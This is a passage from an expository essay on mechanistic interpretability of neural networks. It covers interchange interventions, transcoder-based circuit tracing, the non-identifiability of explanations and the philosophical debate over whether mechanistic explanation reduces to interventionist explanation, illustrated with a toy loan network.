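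The benchmark also shows that a perfect score can mean little. When testers swapped a layer's whole activity, accuracy for the answer letter reached 100 per cent at the best layer because, as with Model A, swapping everything at the right point carries the answer along. The same swap scored only 72 per cent for the position, since it also moved the letter.

These tests leave out every case in which the model gets the base or source input wrong. This makes the comparison between methods cleaner, but passing the tests is no evidence that a surrogate accounts for the model's mistakes, which are often what people most want explained.

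A second part of the benchmark concerns circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and the connections between them. Testers replace everything outside the circuit with its values for a different input and measure how much of the original behaviour survives:

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Here m is the strength of the model's preference between two answers, measured for the circuit C, for the full network N and for the network with every component replaced. Mueller and colleagues call this ratio faithfulness, although it compares outputs, as fidelity does. A high score therefore does not establish what the circuit's components do.

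*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entries improved substantially on these scores for locating variables by learning non-linear maps instead of rotations. Such maps might help to find a carried 1 that rotations miss. But more flexible maps also make it easier for a wrong algorithm to pass, and the next section explains how far Sutter and colleagues have shown this can go.

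### Replacing the layers of a language model

All of these tests start with a guess about the algorithm. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a method that doesn't need one. It builds a replacement model, which does part of a language model's work using components that people can interpret.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. In each layer, a step called attention moves information between positions in the text, and a block of neurons then processes the information at each position. The replacement model keeps the attention steps and substitutes new parts for the neurons.

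The new parts come from a transcoder. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a layer's activity as a combination of features, whereas a transcoder takes what enters a block of neurons and predicts what comes out, so it can stand in for the block. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), researchers had trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and used the method to study a circuit in the much smaller GPT-2 Small. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. If x_ℓ is the information that enters layer ℓ, the features' activity is

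a_ℓ = J(E_ℓ x_ℓ),

and the prediction of the output of the layer's neurons is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ D_{k→ℓ} a_k, summed over layers k up to and including ℓ.

E and D are learned weights, and J sets any value below a threshold to 0. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ_ℓ and the true output and adds a penalty for active features, so only a few are active at a time. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active for each token.

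When the researchers ran this replacement model, its most likely next token matched the original's in 50 per cent of cases. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Still, errors build up from layer to layer, and a surrogate that disagrees with the original on half the tested tokens is hard to accept as an account of it.

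The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each text they study. They add the difference between each neuron block's true output and the transcoder's prediction back into the model as an error term. They also freeze the attention pattern, which determines how much information each position takes from the others, at its original values. The local model then reproduces the original model's output exactly.

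This exactness comes from the corrections and is not evidence that the transcoder is right. We can correct the income rule, "approve if x1 = 1", in the same way. It gives 0 for the applicant (0,1,1), whom the loan network approves, so we add a correction of 1, and the corrected rule matches the network for her. If her debt becomes high, the income rule still gives 0 and the correction still adds 1, so the corrected rule approves her while the network refuses her.

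### Attribution graphs

With the attention pattern frozen, the features affect each other in a simple way, and the researchers can draw the whole calculation as a graph. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the text, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of the arrow from a feature s to a feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activity of s and w(s→t) is the weight that connects the two in the local model. The arrows that enter a feature add up to its total input, and the feature is active if this total passes its threshold. Error terms have no incoming arrows, since nothing in the graph explains them.

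Even for a short text, the graph can have millions of arrows. A program removes the nodes with the least influence on the output, which typically eliminates nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by a fifth. As with decision trees, making the graph smaller makes it less complete. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features rather than error terms. For one text, the score was 0.87 for a graph of 236 nodes, 0.70 for 55 nodes and 0.58 for 27 nodes. The researchers then group similar features by hand and label the groups.

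In one of their examples, the 18-layer model correctly completes the acronym of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, as NDAG. The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that favour each word's initial letter, and from there to features that favour the output "DAG". A researcher can test these arrows by intervening on the original model. When the team reversed the activity of the features for one of these words, the features for its initial became weaker, as the graph predicted.

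For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, has several parallel paths. One path computes the last digit, 5, from 6 + 9. Others estimate the size of the sum, and combining the paths gives 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, but the last digit changed to 8, as in 9 + 9. By the same pattern, suppressing the features for the 9 would have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

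This description doesn't include a carried 1, the variable used in the school algorithm. If a language model combines rough estimates with a separate calculation of the last digit, a search for that variable should find little, which is consistent with the benchmark result. The benchmark tested different models, though, so the two results don't confirm each other.

The graph also includes features for particular pairs of digits, and there is a mathematical reason for such an intermediate step. A feature's total input is a sum of contributions from the two numbers. Writing f for this total, we have

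f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4).

Suppose a feature was active whenever f was above 0, and was active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Then f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) would be positive. Because this sum equals f(1, 3) + f(2, 4), at least one of those two terms would also be positive, and the feature would respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 as well. Therefore, no single feature computed directly from the two numbers can detect "the sum is 5". A mechanist would welcome this result because it explains why the parts have to be organised in stages.

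*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to a wider set of case studies on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one of them, the model has features for being unable to answer, and other features switch these off when the question is about somebody well known. An ordinary attribution graph omits this step because it shows only active features, so the researchers found it by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

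### What the graphs leave out

Because the attention pattern is frozen, the graphs don't show why the model moved information where it did. When asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers B. The graph traces this answer to the letter B in the question but doesn't show how the model picked out 1945. Ameisen and colleagues say that such graphs are "essentially useless" where attention performs the important computation. *MIB* found some of its clearest causal variables on multiple-choice questions, so interchange interventions may be a better tool for them.

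Error terms can also dominate a graph. The model refused a request for malicious software written in scrambled spelling, but almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled text were error terms, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal.

Researchers can also mislabel features. When they checked addition features on every possible sum, they found that they had misread many of them from examples alone. For instance, they had thought one feature was for any sum ending in 5, but it was for "6 + 9". Addition is unusual in allowing such a complete check, which isn't possible for features such as those for refusing a request or recognising a person.

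A label can also be broader than any single feature. The researchers wrote twelve texts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active for all twelve. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that such results are a problem only if a network has one true division into parts. They think different divisions may suit different purposes, and see causal abstraction as a way to make that idea precise. This seems right about the size of the parts, but once a researcher has chosen them, whether changing them has the predicted effects is a matter of fact.

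### Right outputs by different steps

Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for the requirement that a replacement model work by the same mechanisms as the original. They acknowledge that training doesn't guarantee it. Even a transcoder that made no errors on its training data might have learned a different function and might therefore go wrong on unusual inputs. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same ordered list and you can't tell from the list which one was used.

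They hoped to reduce the problem by matching the original layer by layer, not only at the output. The loan network shows why this may not be enough. The rival causal model from the first section, in which h has no effect on the decision, matches the network's value of h and its decision for every applicant, so only an intervention on h reveals the difference.

A cross-layer transcoder can learn shortcuts of this kind because its features write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small network for yes/no logic whose true steps are known. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps, so its explanation matched the network's behaviour but hid the intermediate stages. According to the paper's title, training rewards such shortcuts, but this one toy case doesn't establish how often they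 occur in language models.

Ameisen and colleagues had seen a possible example when they asked their model to complete an analogy by naming the country that is to Copenhagen as Croatia is to Zagreb. The model used information about Copenhagen in many successive layers. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph had a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer transcoder put them all in the first layer, which makes the graph shorter and easier to read. But if the original model has features for Copenhagen and Denmark that strengthen each other over several layers, the shorter graph leaves that process out and so is wrong about the model's steps.

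Perturbing the original model is therefore essential. The team compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the actual effect of removing the first feature from the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also perturbed the local replacement model and the original in the same way. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of about 0.8 (1 is perfect). The discrepancies grew with each layer, and many layers later the replacement predicted the effects much less well.

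The checks on individual graphs were more lenient than this. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once, checked whether the effect went in the right direction, and used whichever range of layers gave the largest effect. They describe this validation as very coarse. It supports the claim that the "Digital" features help to produce the D in "DAG", but it doesn't confirm the exact strength of any arrow.

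A replacement model that passes only coarse checks is close to what Craver calls a mechanism sketch, though its parts may be artifacts of the method. Interchange interventions on a small causal model give firmer results but cover less. In Alpaca, they give evidence for two variables in one task, while an attribution graph provides hundreds of hypothesized parts for almost any text but leaves most of the arrows untested.

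*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a forerunner of circuit tracing: studies from the 1990s that extracted finite automata (sets of states with rules for moving between them) from networks that read sequences. Among newer approaches it lists weight-sparse training, which tries to avoid the gap between the surrogate and the original. This method keeps most of a network's connections at zero from the start so that its circuits are easier to read, and a researcher can then study the network's actual parts without a transcoder. Like Rudin's advice to train an understandable model in the first place, it doesn't help explain a network that is already in use.

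## When several surrogates fit equally well

Interchange interventions ruled out Model B as an account of the loan network with one hidden unit. But when a surrogate passes every such test, other surrogates may too. An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence singles it out from the other candidates.

Identifiability can fail because of underspecification, meaning that many models fit the same data. When high income and low debt always go together in the bank's files, "approve if x1 = 1" and "approve if x2 = 1" both fit perfectly. The twelve five-split trees all fit perfectly even when the data include all eight types of applicant.

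Failure can also come from overdetermination, where the network contains several pathways that are each enough to produce the output. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, underspecification mainly affects methods that fit predictions to data, while overdetermination mainly affects methods that intervene on the network.

### Two copies of one unit

To see how overdetermination works, we can duplicate the loan network's hidden unit:

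h₁ = h₂ = max(0, x1 + x2 + x3 − 1), and the network approves if h₁ + h₂ ≥ 1.

The decisions are the same as before, because the sum is 0 for the applicants the network refuses and 2 or 4 for the others. If we remove one copy by setting it to 0, the sum is 0, 1 or 2, and the decisions still don't change. A researcher who disabled one unit at a time would conclude that neither copy matters, although disabling both would make the network refuse everyone. McGrath and colleagues found something similar in language models in 2023. When they disabled a component, other pathways compensated, and they named this the hydra effect.

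Researchers who look for circuits usually disable everything outside the proposed circuit instead. Here h₁ alone, h₂ alone, and both together each reproduce all eight decisions. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between h₁ and h₂. Swapping the two copies leaves the network unchanged, so no rule that treats them alike can break the tie. *Dead Salmons* proves this for an even simpler network, which copies a single yes/no input twice.

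Intervening on one copy at a time works better. If we replace only h₁ with its value for another applicant, the network approves the loan whenever the base or source applicant qualifies. The table compares three surrogates on the 64 pairs of base and source.

| Surrogate | Predicted decision after the swap | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| only h₁ matters | the source's decision | 48 of 64 |
| only h₂ matters | the base's decision | 48 of 64 |
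| either copy is enough | approval if the base or the source qualifies | 64 of 64 |

This was easy because we knew which units were copies. In a large network, a backup pathway may operate only for some inputs. How to find the interventions that would reveal such a pathway is an open problem, according to *Dead Salmons*.

### Queries, candidates and errors

*Dead Salmons* generalises from such cases by making precise its view of explanations as surrogates that answer causal queries. A researcher first has to fix three things:

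- the queries, and how much weight each one gets (written μ);
- the class of admissible surrogates (E);
- a measure of error (D), which compares the surrogate's answer to a query with the network's.

The risk of a surrogate e is its average error,

L(e) = average over queries q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q).

The task is identifiable if exactly one surrogate in E has the lowest risk, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. Familiar scores fit this scheme. If the error is 1 whenever the decisions differ, then L is 1 minus fidelity when the queries are ordinary inputs, and 1 minus interchange-intervention accuracy when they are interchange interventions.

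Adding queries can only shorten the list of surrogates with zero risk, so a researcher cannot narrow several such surrogates to one by using fewer queries. Considering fewer candidates can shorten the list to one, but if the researcher considers very few, they have assumed that the explanation is unique rather than shown it.

*Dead Salmons* separates four ways for an explanation to go wrong:

- Estimation error: the result depends on a small sample, a random seed or an uncorrected statistical test.
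- Misspecification: even the best admissible surrogate fits poorly.
- Non-identifiability: incompatible surrogates fit equally well.
- Mismatch: the researcher measured one thing and made a claim about another.

Poor fit and ties can occur together. If we allow only loan trees with one split, three tie for best, and each gets a quarter of the decisions wrong. A larger sample would fix neither problem.

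### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

The paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The equivalent check for a method of explaining networks is to run it on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so any mechanism the method finds there is spurious.

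The paper ran this check on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict some property from a network's internal activity. The probes were trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activity of BERT, a language model. On 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies.

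The words of a review carry information about its sentiment, and random layers pass much of that information on. The probes correctly detected this information, but their success does not show that BERT computed it.

Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied non-identifiability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using toy networks small enough for an exhaustive search through the candidate explanations. According to *Dead Salmons*, they found many incompatible explanations, whether they looked for circuits first or began with an algorithm and looked for matching internal states. They found such explanations in random networks too. Many incompatible circuits remained even when they kept only those that were both faithful and minimal. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, describe the relationship between circuits and algorithms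 as many-to-many, since one circuit can fit several algorithms and vice versa.

Nobody can repeat an exhaustive search on a large language model, so it is uncertain how common the problem is there. Larger networks have many more components to combine, so there is little reason to expect the problem to disappear.

### A map that can match any algorithm

The alignment map is another source of freedom. Most researchers use rotations or other linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, a network can pass every interchange intervention for any algorithm that solves its task. The theorem has five assumptions:

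1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as sentences can.
2. No two inputs produce the same internal state in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
4. The algorithm's steps can be assigned to the network's layers in the right order, with at least one unit in each layer left over.
5. The network solves the task.

The loan network violates the second assumption, because h is 0 for four different applicants. That is why no way of reading P (high income and low debt) from h could save Model B. But suppose we add a unit

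g = x1 + 2·x2 + 4·x3,

which gives each of the eight types of applicant a different number from 0 to 7, and suppose the last step ignores it. The network still decides by h alone and never checks for high income and low debt together. Model B can now pass all 64 tests.

We can describe each state (h, g) by two new coordinates, the value of P and the applicant's identity. Setting P to 1 for the applicant (1,0,0) creates a combination that no real applicant produces, so we can choose which internal state it stands for. Model B predicts approval for this combination, so we choose an unused state with h = 1. For any such combination where Model B predicts refusal, we choose an unused state with h = 0. The network's output then always matches Model B's prediction, but only because we used those predictions to construct the map.

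Sutter and colleagues also tested whether a training procedure can find such maps. In one experiment, a small network had to compute from four lists of numbers whether two comparisons gave the same result: whether the first list equals the second, and whether the third equals the fourth. With linear maps, the variables for these comparisons were much harder to find in the third layer than in the earlier ones, but with non-linear maps accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The most flexible maps scored over 80 per cent even on networks with random weights.

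Their other main experiment tested Pythia, a family of language models, on finishing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Only the two largest models tested, with 160 and 410 million parameters, had learned the task. Yet non-linear maps reached 100 per cent interchange-intervention accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size.

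The theorem doesn't cover these random models, because they don't solve the task and so violate the fifth assumption. The experiments therefore go beyond the theorem. They also show that a map can exist without being easy to find. One proposed algorithm for the comparison task, which stores the first list, stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear map was too small to extract it.

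### Restricting the map

The obvious response is to allow only linear maps, and in the loan example this works. A rotation would swap one combination of h and g, with weights α and β such that α² + β² = 1. For the base (1,0,0), the new value of h would be

α² + 4αβ with the source (1,0,1), and

α² + 2αβ with the source (1,1,0).

Model B refuses in the first case and approves in the second, so the first value would have to be below 1 and the second at least 1. But if the second is at least 1, αβ can't be negative, and the first must be at least as large as the second, so no rotation can make Model B pass both tests.

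With this restriction, we miss any variable that the network stores in a non-linear form. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks do this, including recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. If a linear search doesn't find a variable, as with the carried 1 on the smaller model in the addition benchmark, the network may still contain it.

In the largest Pythia model tested, scores for linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible maps scored nearly 100 per cent throughout. This makes the linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't justify this formally. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so these maps may do part of the task themselves.

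Simplicity can also guide the choice between surrogates. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have developed criteria of this sort for mechanistic interpretability. We can use such criteria to rule out needlessly complicated candidates, but not to choose between h₁ and h₂.

### Random networks and new inputs

Comparing a result with random networks is cheap. If B random networks go through the same analysis, *Dead Salmons* calculates the p-value as

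p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

A low p-value means that random networks rarely do as well. Twenty random networks are enough for p to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, since the lowest possible value is then 1/21. If the random networks all score 100 per cent, as they could with Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps, p is 1 and the trained network's perfect score is no evidence for the surrogate.

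What the test shows depends on what the researcher randomises. The paper trained probes to predict the coordinates of places from the activity of a Pythia model. The model's initial representations of the place names, before any layer had processed them, already accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this only to about 38 per cent. A comparison that kept the initial representations and randomised the later layers could therefore show what those layers had added, but it would leave out the geography already in the model's representations of words. Passing the test also doesn't help researchers choose between rival explanations of the trained network, because both copies of h would beat their random counterparts equally well.

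Testing on new inputs seems the most useful check on a flexible map, because a map that merely memorises its training examples should fail on new ones. In the sentence task, Sutter and colleagues' maps did well on unseen sentences with familiar names but poorly on those with only new names. Wu and colleagues' alignments in Alpaca passed similar checks.

Someone still has to decide which inputs are new in a way that matters, and a test that reused the names would have missed the problem here. The check also can't be run when no new inputs remain. The loan network has only eight inputs, and our map for Model B covers them all. When behaviour is overdetermined, the check cannot choose between a circuit containing only h₁ and one containing only h₂, because both would generalise equally well.

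### Certainty about a score

Reported scores usually come from a sample of interventions, and researchers may stop sampling when the result looks good. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks the results and whenever they stop. With a sample size fixed in advance, a standard formula gives the number of tests needed to estimate a score to within ε:

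n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where δ is the accepted chance of error. Estimating a score to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence takes 738 tests. Asiaee's preferred method adapts to how much the results vary and can need far fewer. One surrogate for a digit classifier kept 256 of a layer's 512 units. Confirming that its score was at least 90 per cent took 64 tests, compared with 1,141 for a simpler method that also allows repeated checking.

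That surrogate scored 99 per cent when each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but only 69 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent. The interval around either score can be narrow and correct, so the researcher has to state and defend the choice of swap probability as well as the interval.

Asiaee also measured five circuits in GPT-2 Small, all for a sentence task like the one above. They contained between 3 and 13 attention heads, which are parts of the model's attention steps. Each circuit restored at least 95 per cent of the model's normal behaviour, with 95 per cent confidence. The larger circuits may simply contain the smaller ones, but we can't tell from the scores alone which heads belong to the mechanism.

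Asiaee says that the method addresses estimation, not identification. The duplicated loan network shows the difference. Running all 64 swaps of h₁ leaves no sampling error, but the surrogates "only h₁ matters" and "only h₂ matters" still tie at exactly 75 per cent.

### Counting equivalent explanations as one

A researcher can report equally good explanations as a group instead of choosing between them. For the circuits in the duplicated network, the report would be that either copy is enough, which is more accurate than naming only one.

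Sun and Toneva develop a version of this idea for comparing networks. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test doesn't require knowing the interpretations. They create variants of each network by altering components outside the relevant circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then check whether each network's internal activity is more similar to that of its own variant or to that of the other network. If the two networks share an interpretation, the two outcomes should be about equally common, and the score, called congruity, is close to 1. If each network always resembles its own variant more, the score is 0.

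One experiment used networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The networks implemented six hand-written algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, with 100 different networks for each algorithm. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and averaged only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. Congruity can therefore reveal degrees of similarity that the networks' outputs would not.

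On a sentence task with two names, congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and another in the Pythia models. If the result holds more widely, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one.

A high score doesn't identify the shared algorithm, though, so someone still has to explain at least one of the networks. Using the method also requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, and finding a circuit is open to the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues described. The method measures similarity with linear maps, so it may miss non-linear similarities.

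Equivalence also depends on the chosen level of detail and on which alignment maps are allowed. The original and duplicated loan networks share an interpretation if we describe them only as counting favourable answers and comparing the count with two. They don't if we describe them unit by unit, because disabling one hidden unit makes the original refuse everyone but changes none of the duplicated network's decisions.

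## Whether mechanistic explanation reduces to interventionist explanation

If we disable the hidden unit of the original loan network, the network refuses everyone, and this is good evidence that the unit belongs to the mechanism. If all evidence about mechanisms is of this kind, a mechanistic explanation may be no more than a collection of answers to what-if questions about the inside of a system. The argument for this view has three premises:

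1. A mechanistic explanation cites parts, their activities and their organisation.
2. A part is relevant to what the whole does if changing the part changes the whole's behaviour and changing the whole's behaviour changes the part.
3. Activities and organisation are dependencies that hold under intervention.
4. Therefore, a mechanistic explanation is a set of interventionist explanations at a finer grain.

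If the argument succeeds, every mechanistic explanation is interventionist, but many interventionist explanations are still not mechanistic. The five-split tree is one of these, because the network does not follow its steps, whether or not premises 2 and 3 are true. Premise 1 is close to the definition of a mechanism, so the dispute is about premises 2 and 3.

### Changing the part and changing the whole

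The second premise comes from Craver's 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, which calls it mutual manipulability. Craver proposed it as a test of constitutive relevance, which a part has when its activity belongs to what the whole does. He took the idea of manipulation from Woodward, so if the test works, the reductionist needs little further argument for the second premise.

Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that the mutual manipulability test cannot work as stated. In Woodward's theory, an intervention on X may affect Y only through X. But a whole can't change unless some of its parts change. When a mimosa folds its leaves, certain cells release potassium ions, lose pressure and collapse. The folding consists of these events, so nobody can intervene on the folding and then observe its effect on the cells. Touching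 the plant changes both together, which makes it a "fat-handed" intervention.

This leaves Craver with two bad options. If interventions must meet Woodward's standard, no part is constitutively relevant to any whole. If we say instead that the touch affects the cells by way of the folding, then constitution is a form of causation. Most mechanists reject that, because they think a cause must be distinct from its effect, and a whole is not distinct from its parts.

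In the blog post *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, Piccinini objects that the critics held Craver to Woodward's definition of an intervention, when Craver had defined his own for this purpose. Beate Krickel, commenting on the post, doubts that Craver's version avoids the problem. She points out that if the definition were relaxed so that an intervention may affect a whole and its parts at once, we would have to know that something is part of the mechanism before we could test whether it is, and we would learn nothing from the test.

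Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, give up interventions on wholes. They treat what the whole does as a process that leads from an input to an output. Their main example is a roundworm that backs away when something touches its head. Experimenters who seem to intervene on the worm's retreat really intervene on its input, the touch, and then record from a neuron while the worm retreats. Craver and colleagues list three experiments and a further condition that together establish a part's relevance. For the hidden unit of the loan network, they are:

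- Inhibition: enter the applicant (1,1,0) but hold h at 0. The decision changes from approval to refusal.
- Stimulation: enter (0,0,0) but set h to 1. The network approves.
- Activation: enter (1,1,0) and change nothing else. The network approves, and h is 1.
- Matching: the values of h in the first two experiments must be of the same kind, and in the same range, as those that occur in the third.

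The matching condition rules out misleading results. Stimulating the worm's touch neuron violently enough can kill the neuron, but brushing the worm's head with a hair can't, so the neuron's death is not part of how the worm responds to touch. Similarly, setting h to 50 leads to approval, but no applicant produces that value. Interchange interventions meet the condition automatically because they only use values that the network computes from some input.

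Craver and colleagues conclude that constitutive relevance is causal betweenness: the part lies on the way from the input to the output. They treat the experiments as sufficient but not necessary evidence for this. A person with two kidneys can lose one without losing control of the blood's salt balance, so the inhibition experiment fails to detect either kidney's role. The same problem arises in the network with two copies of the hidden unit. The experiments also fail to detect the role of the bracket that holds a bicycle's pedal spindle in place. The bicycle won't go without the bracket, but pedalling doesn't change it and stimulating it doesn't drive the bicycle. The loan network's approval threshold is like the bracket, since no applicant alters it and the network can't decide without it.

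Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, reply that this rescue gives up what Craver wanted. The experiments now concern an input, an intermediate step and an output, which are ordinary causes and effects, so constitutive explanation becomes a kind of causal explanation. Touching the worm doesn't change how it responds to touch. Someone would have to rewire its brain to do that. Also, because the conditions are only sufficient, a part's failure to meet them never shows that it is irrelevant.

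A reductionist can welcome the first of these criticisms, because if relevance is causal betweenness, the second premise requires only ordinary interventions. But Baumgartner and Casini also argue that a part can pass every test without carrying any influence from the input to the output. In their example, the input affects two intermediate parts, which we can call p and q. Part q always copies the input, while the behaviour of p and of the output depends on a background condition with three settings.

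| Setting | Part p | The output is on when | Test that p passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always on | p and q are both on | inhibition |
| 2 | off, unless an experimenter switches it on | p is on | stimulation |
| 3 | copies the input | q is on | activation |

In settings 1 and 2 the input has no effect on p, and in setting 3 p has no effect on the output. So the input never affects the output through p, even though p passes all three tests at matching values. A researcher can avoid this mistake by keeping the setting fixed, holding q constant and checking whether changing the input still changes the output. This matters for language models, where the rest of the text acts as a background condition. A researcher who used a different text for each experiment could easily conclude that a component plays a role it never does.

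Baumgartner and Casini prefer their own account of constitution, No De-Coupling. Şerban and Holm, in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, summarise it as the view that we should infer constitution because it best explains why nobody can break the link between changes in the whole and changes in its parts. On this account, the second premise fails. Interventions provide evidence for constitution, but the relation itself is not causal. Piccinini objects that the account assumes separate causal paths from an intervention to the whole and to the part. If I push a trolley full of groceries, a single push moves both the trolley and the groceries. Krickel replies that interventionists distinguish paths by the variables they connect, so two variables are enough for two paths. If she is right, the number of paths depends partly on how we describe the trolley.

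### Activities and production

The third premise has its main source in Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, which begins with a block sliding down a slope. Its acceleration is

a = g sin θ − μg cos θ,

where θ is the angle of the slope, g the strength of gravity and μ the friction between the two surfaces. The first term comes from gravity and the second from friction. The friction formula is hardly a law of nature, since anyone can upset it by greasing the slope. But it continues to hold under some changes to the force that presses the block against the surface, and for Woodward that is enough to make the relation causal.

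Greasing the slope changes the friction term but not the gravity term. Woodward calls a system modular if we can in principle change each component in this way without changing the others. He gives four necessary conditions for an acceptable model of a mechanism. The model must describe organised parts. The behaviour of each part must follow a generalisation that holds under interventions. We must be able to change each generalisation independently of the others. Finally, the model must let us see how the overall output would vary if we changed the parts or their inputs.

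With these conditions, an interventionist can draw many of the distinctions that mechanists draw. Suppose a programmer raises the loan network's approval threshold from 1 to 2, so that only the applicant (1,1,1) gets a loan. If the two-of-three rule is read as counting and comparing, only the required count changes, from two to three. In the five-split tree, all three leaves that end in approval have to change. Two become refusals, and the third needs a new question about the applicant's job. Woodward takes it as a sign of a wrong decomposition when changing one supposed component automatically changes others. He would therefore reject the tree as a model of the mechanism, as Kaplan and Craver would, but on purely interventionist grounds.

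Some mechanists think an interventionist account leaves out the activities themselves. Peter Machamer and others, following the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, describe mechanisms with specific causal verbs such as "push", "attract" and "repel". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they doubt that any general theory of what these activities have in common would be illuminating. But general theories of causation now flourish in statistics and computer science, according to the same entry.

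Woodward's counterexample is the bacterium *E. coli*, which makes certain enzymes only when lactose is present. Without lactose, a repressor protein sits on the bacterium's DNA and blocks the genes for the enzymes. When lactose is present, a molecule formed from it binds to the repressor and disables it, so the cell starts to make the enzymes. The molecule causes enzyme production by disabling what would have prevented it, with no obvious transfer of energy from the molecule to the enzymes. Machamer, Darden and Craver list four kinds of basic activity in molecular biology: geometrical-mechanical, electrochemical, energetic and electromagnetic. These may describe each step, but Woodward argues that they don't capture the overall relation between the molecule and the enzymes. Adding up the steps doesn't establish that relation, because A can cause B and B can cause C without A causing C.

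The interventionist account covers this case, because adding or removing lactose changes whether the cell makes the enzymes. The model also predicts what happens when biologists alter one component. Cells with a mutant gene that makes no repressor produce the enzymes at full rate with or without lactose, which they would not do if lactose switched the genes on directly.

Language models contain similar arrangements. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for well-known people switch off the features for being unable to answer. Activities such as "exciting" and "inhibiting" describe both steps, but to say that recognising the name produces the answer, we need to know that the model would have declined if it had not recognised the name.

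Stuart Glennan raises a different objection. On his view, X causes Y roughly when a mechanism connects them, so mechanisms are more basic than causation and can't consist of causal dependencies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he then has to say what a mechanism is without using the idea of causation. In 1996 Glennan appealed to parts that interact according to "direct causal laws". Woodward replies that the generalisations about most mechanisms are too local and have too many exceptions to count as laws.

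In their joint paper, Craver, Glennan and Povich similarly hold that successful interventions are evidence that one event produces another, not what production consists in. This distinction makes sense, since a thermometer reading is likewise evidence of a temperature without being the temperature. But they leave open what production is, and only hope that later work will extend the idea to mechanisms that rely on inhibition. Until someone supplies that account, it is hard to find an explanation that a mechanist would accept but an interventionist would have to reject for lacking production.

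Woodward (2013), in *Mechanistic Explanation*, argues that mechanistic explanations, at least in biology, combine information about what makes a difference with information about space and time, and that they involve finely tuned organisation. If so, a list of dependencies alone would not be a full mechanistic explanation of a nerve cell. The third premise would also have to specify where the parts are and when they act.

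### What changes inside a network

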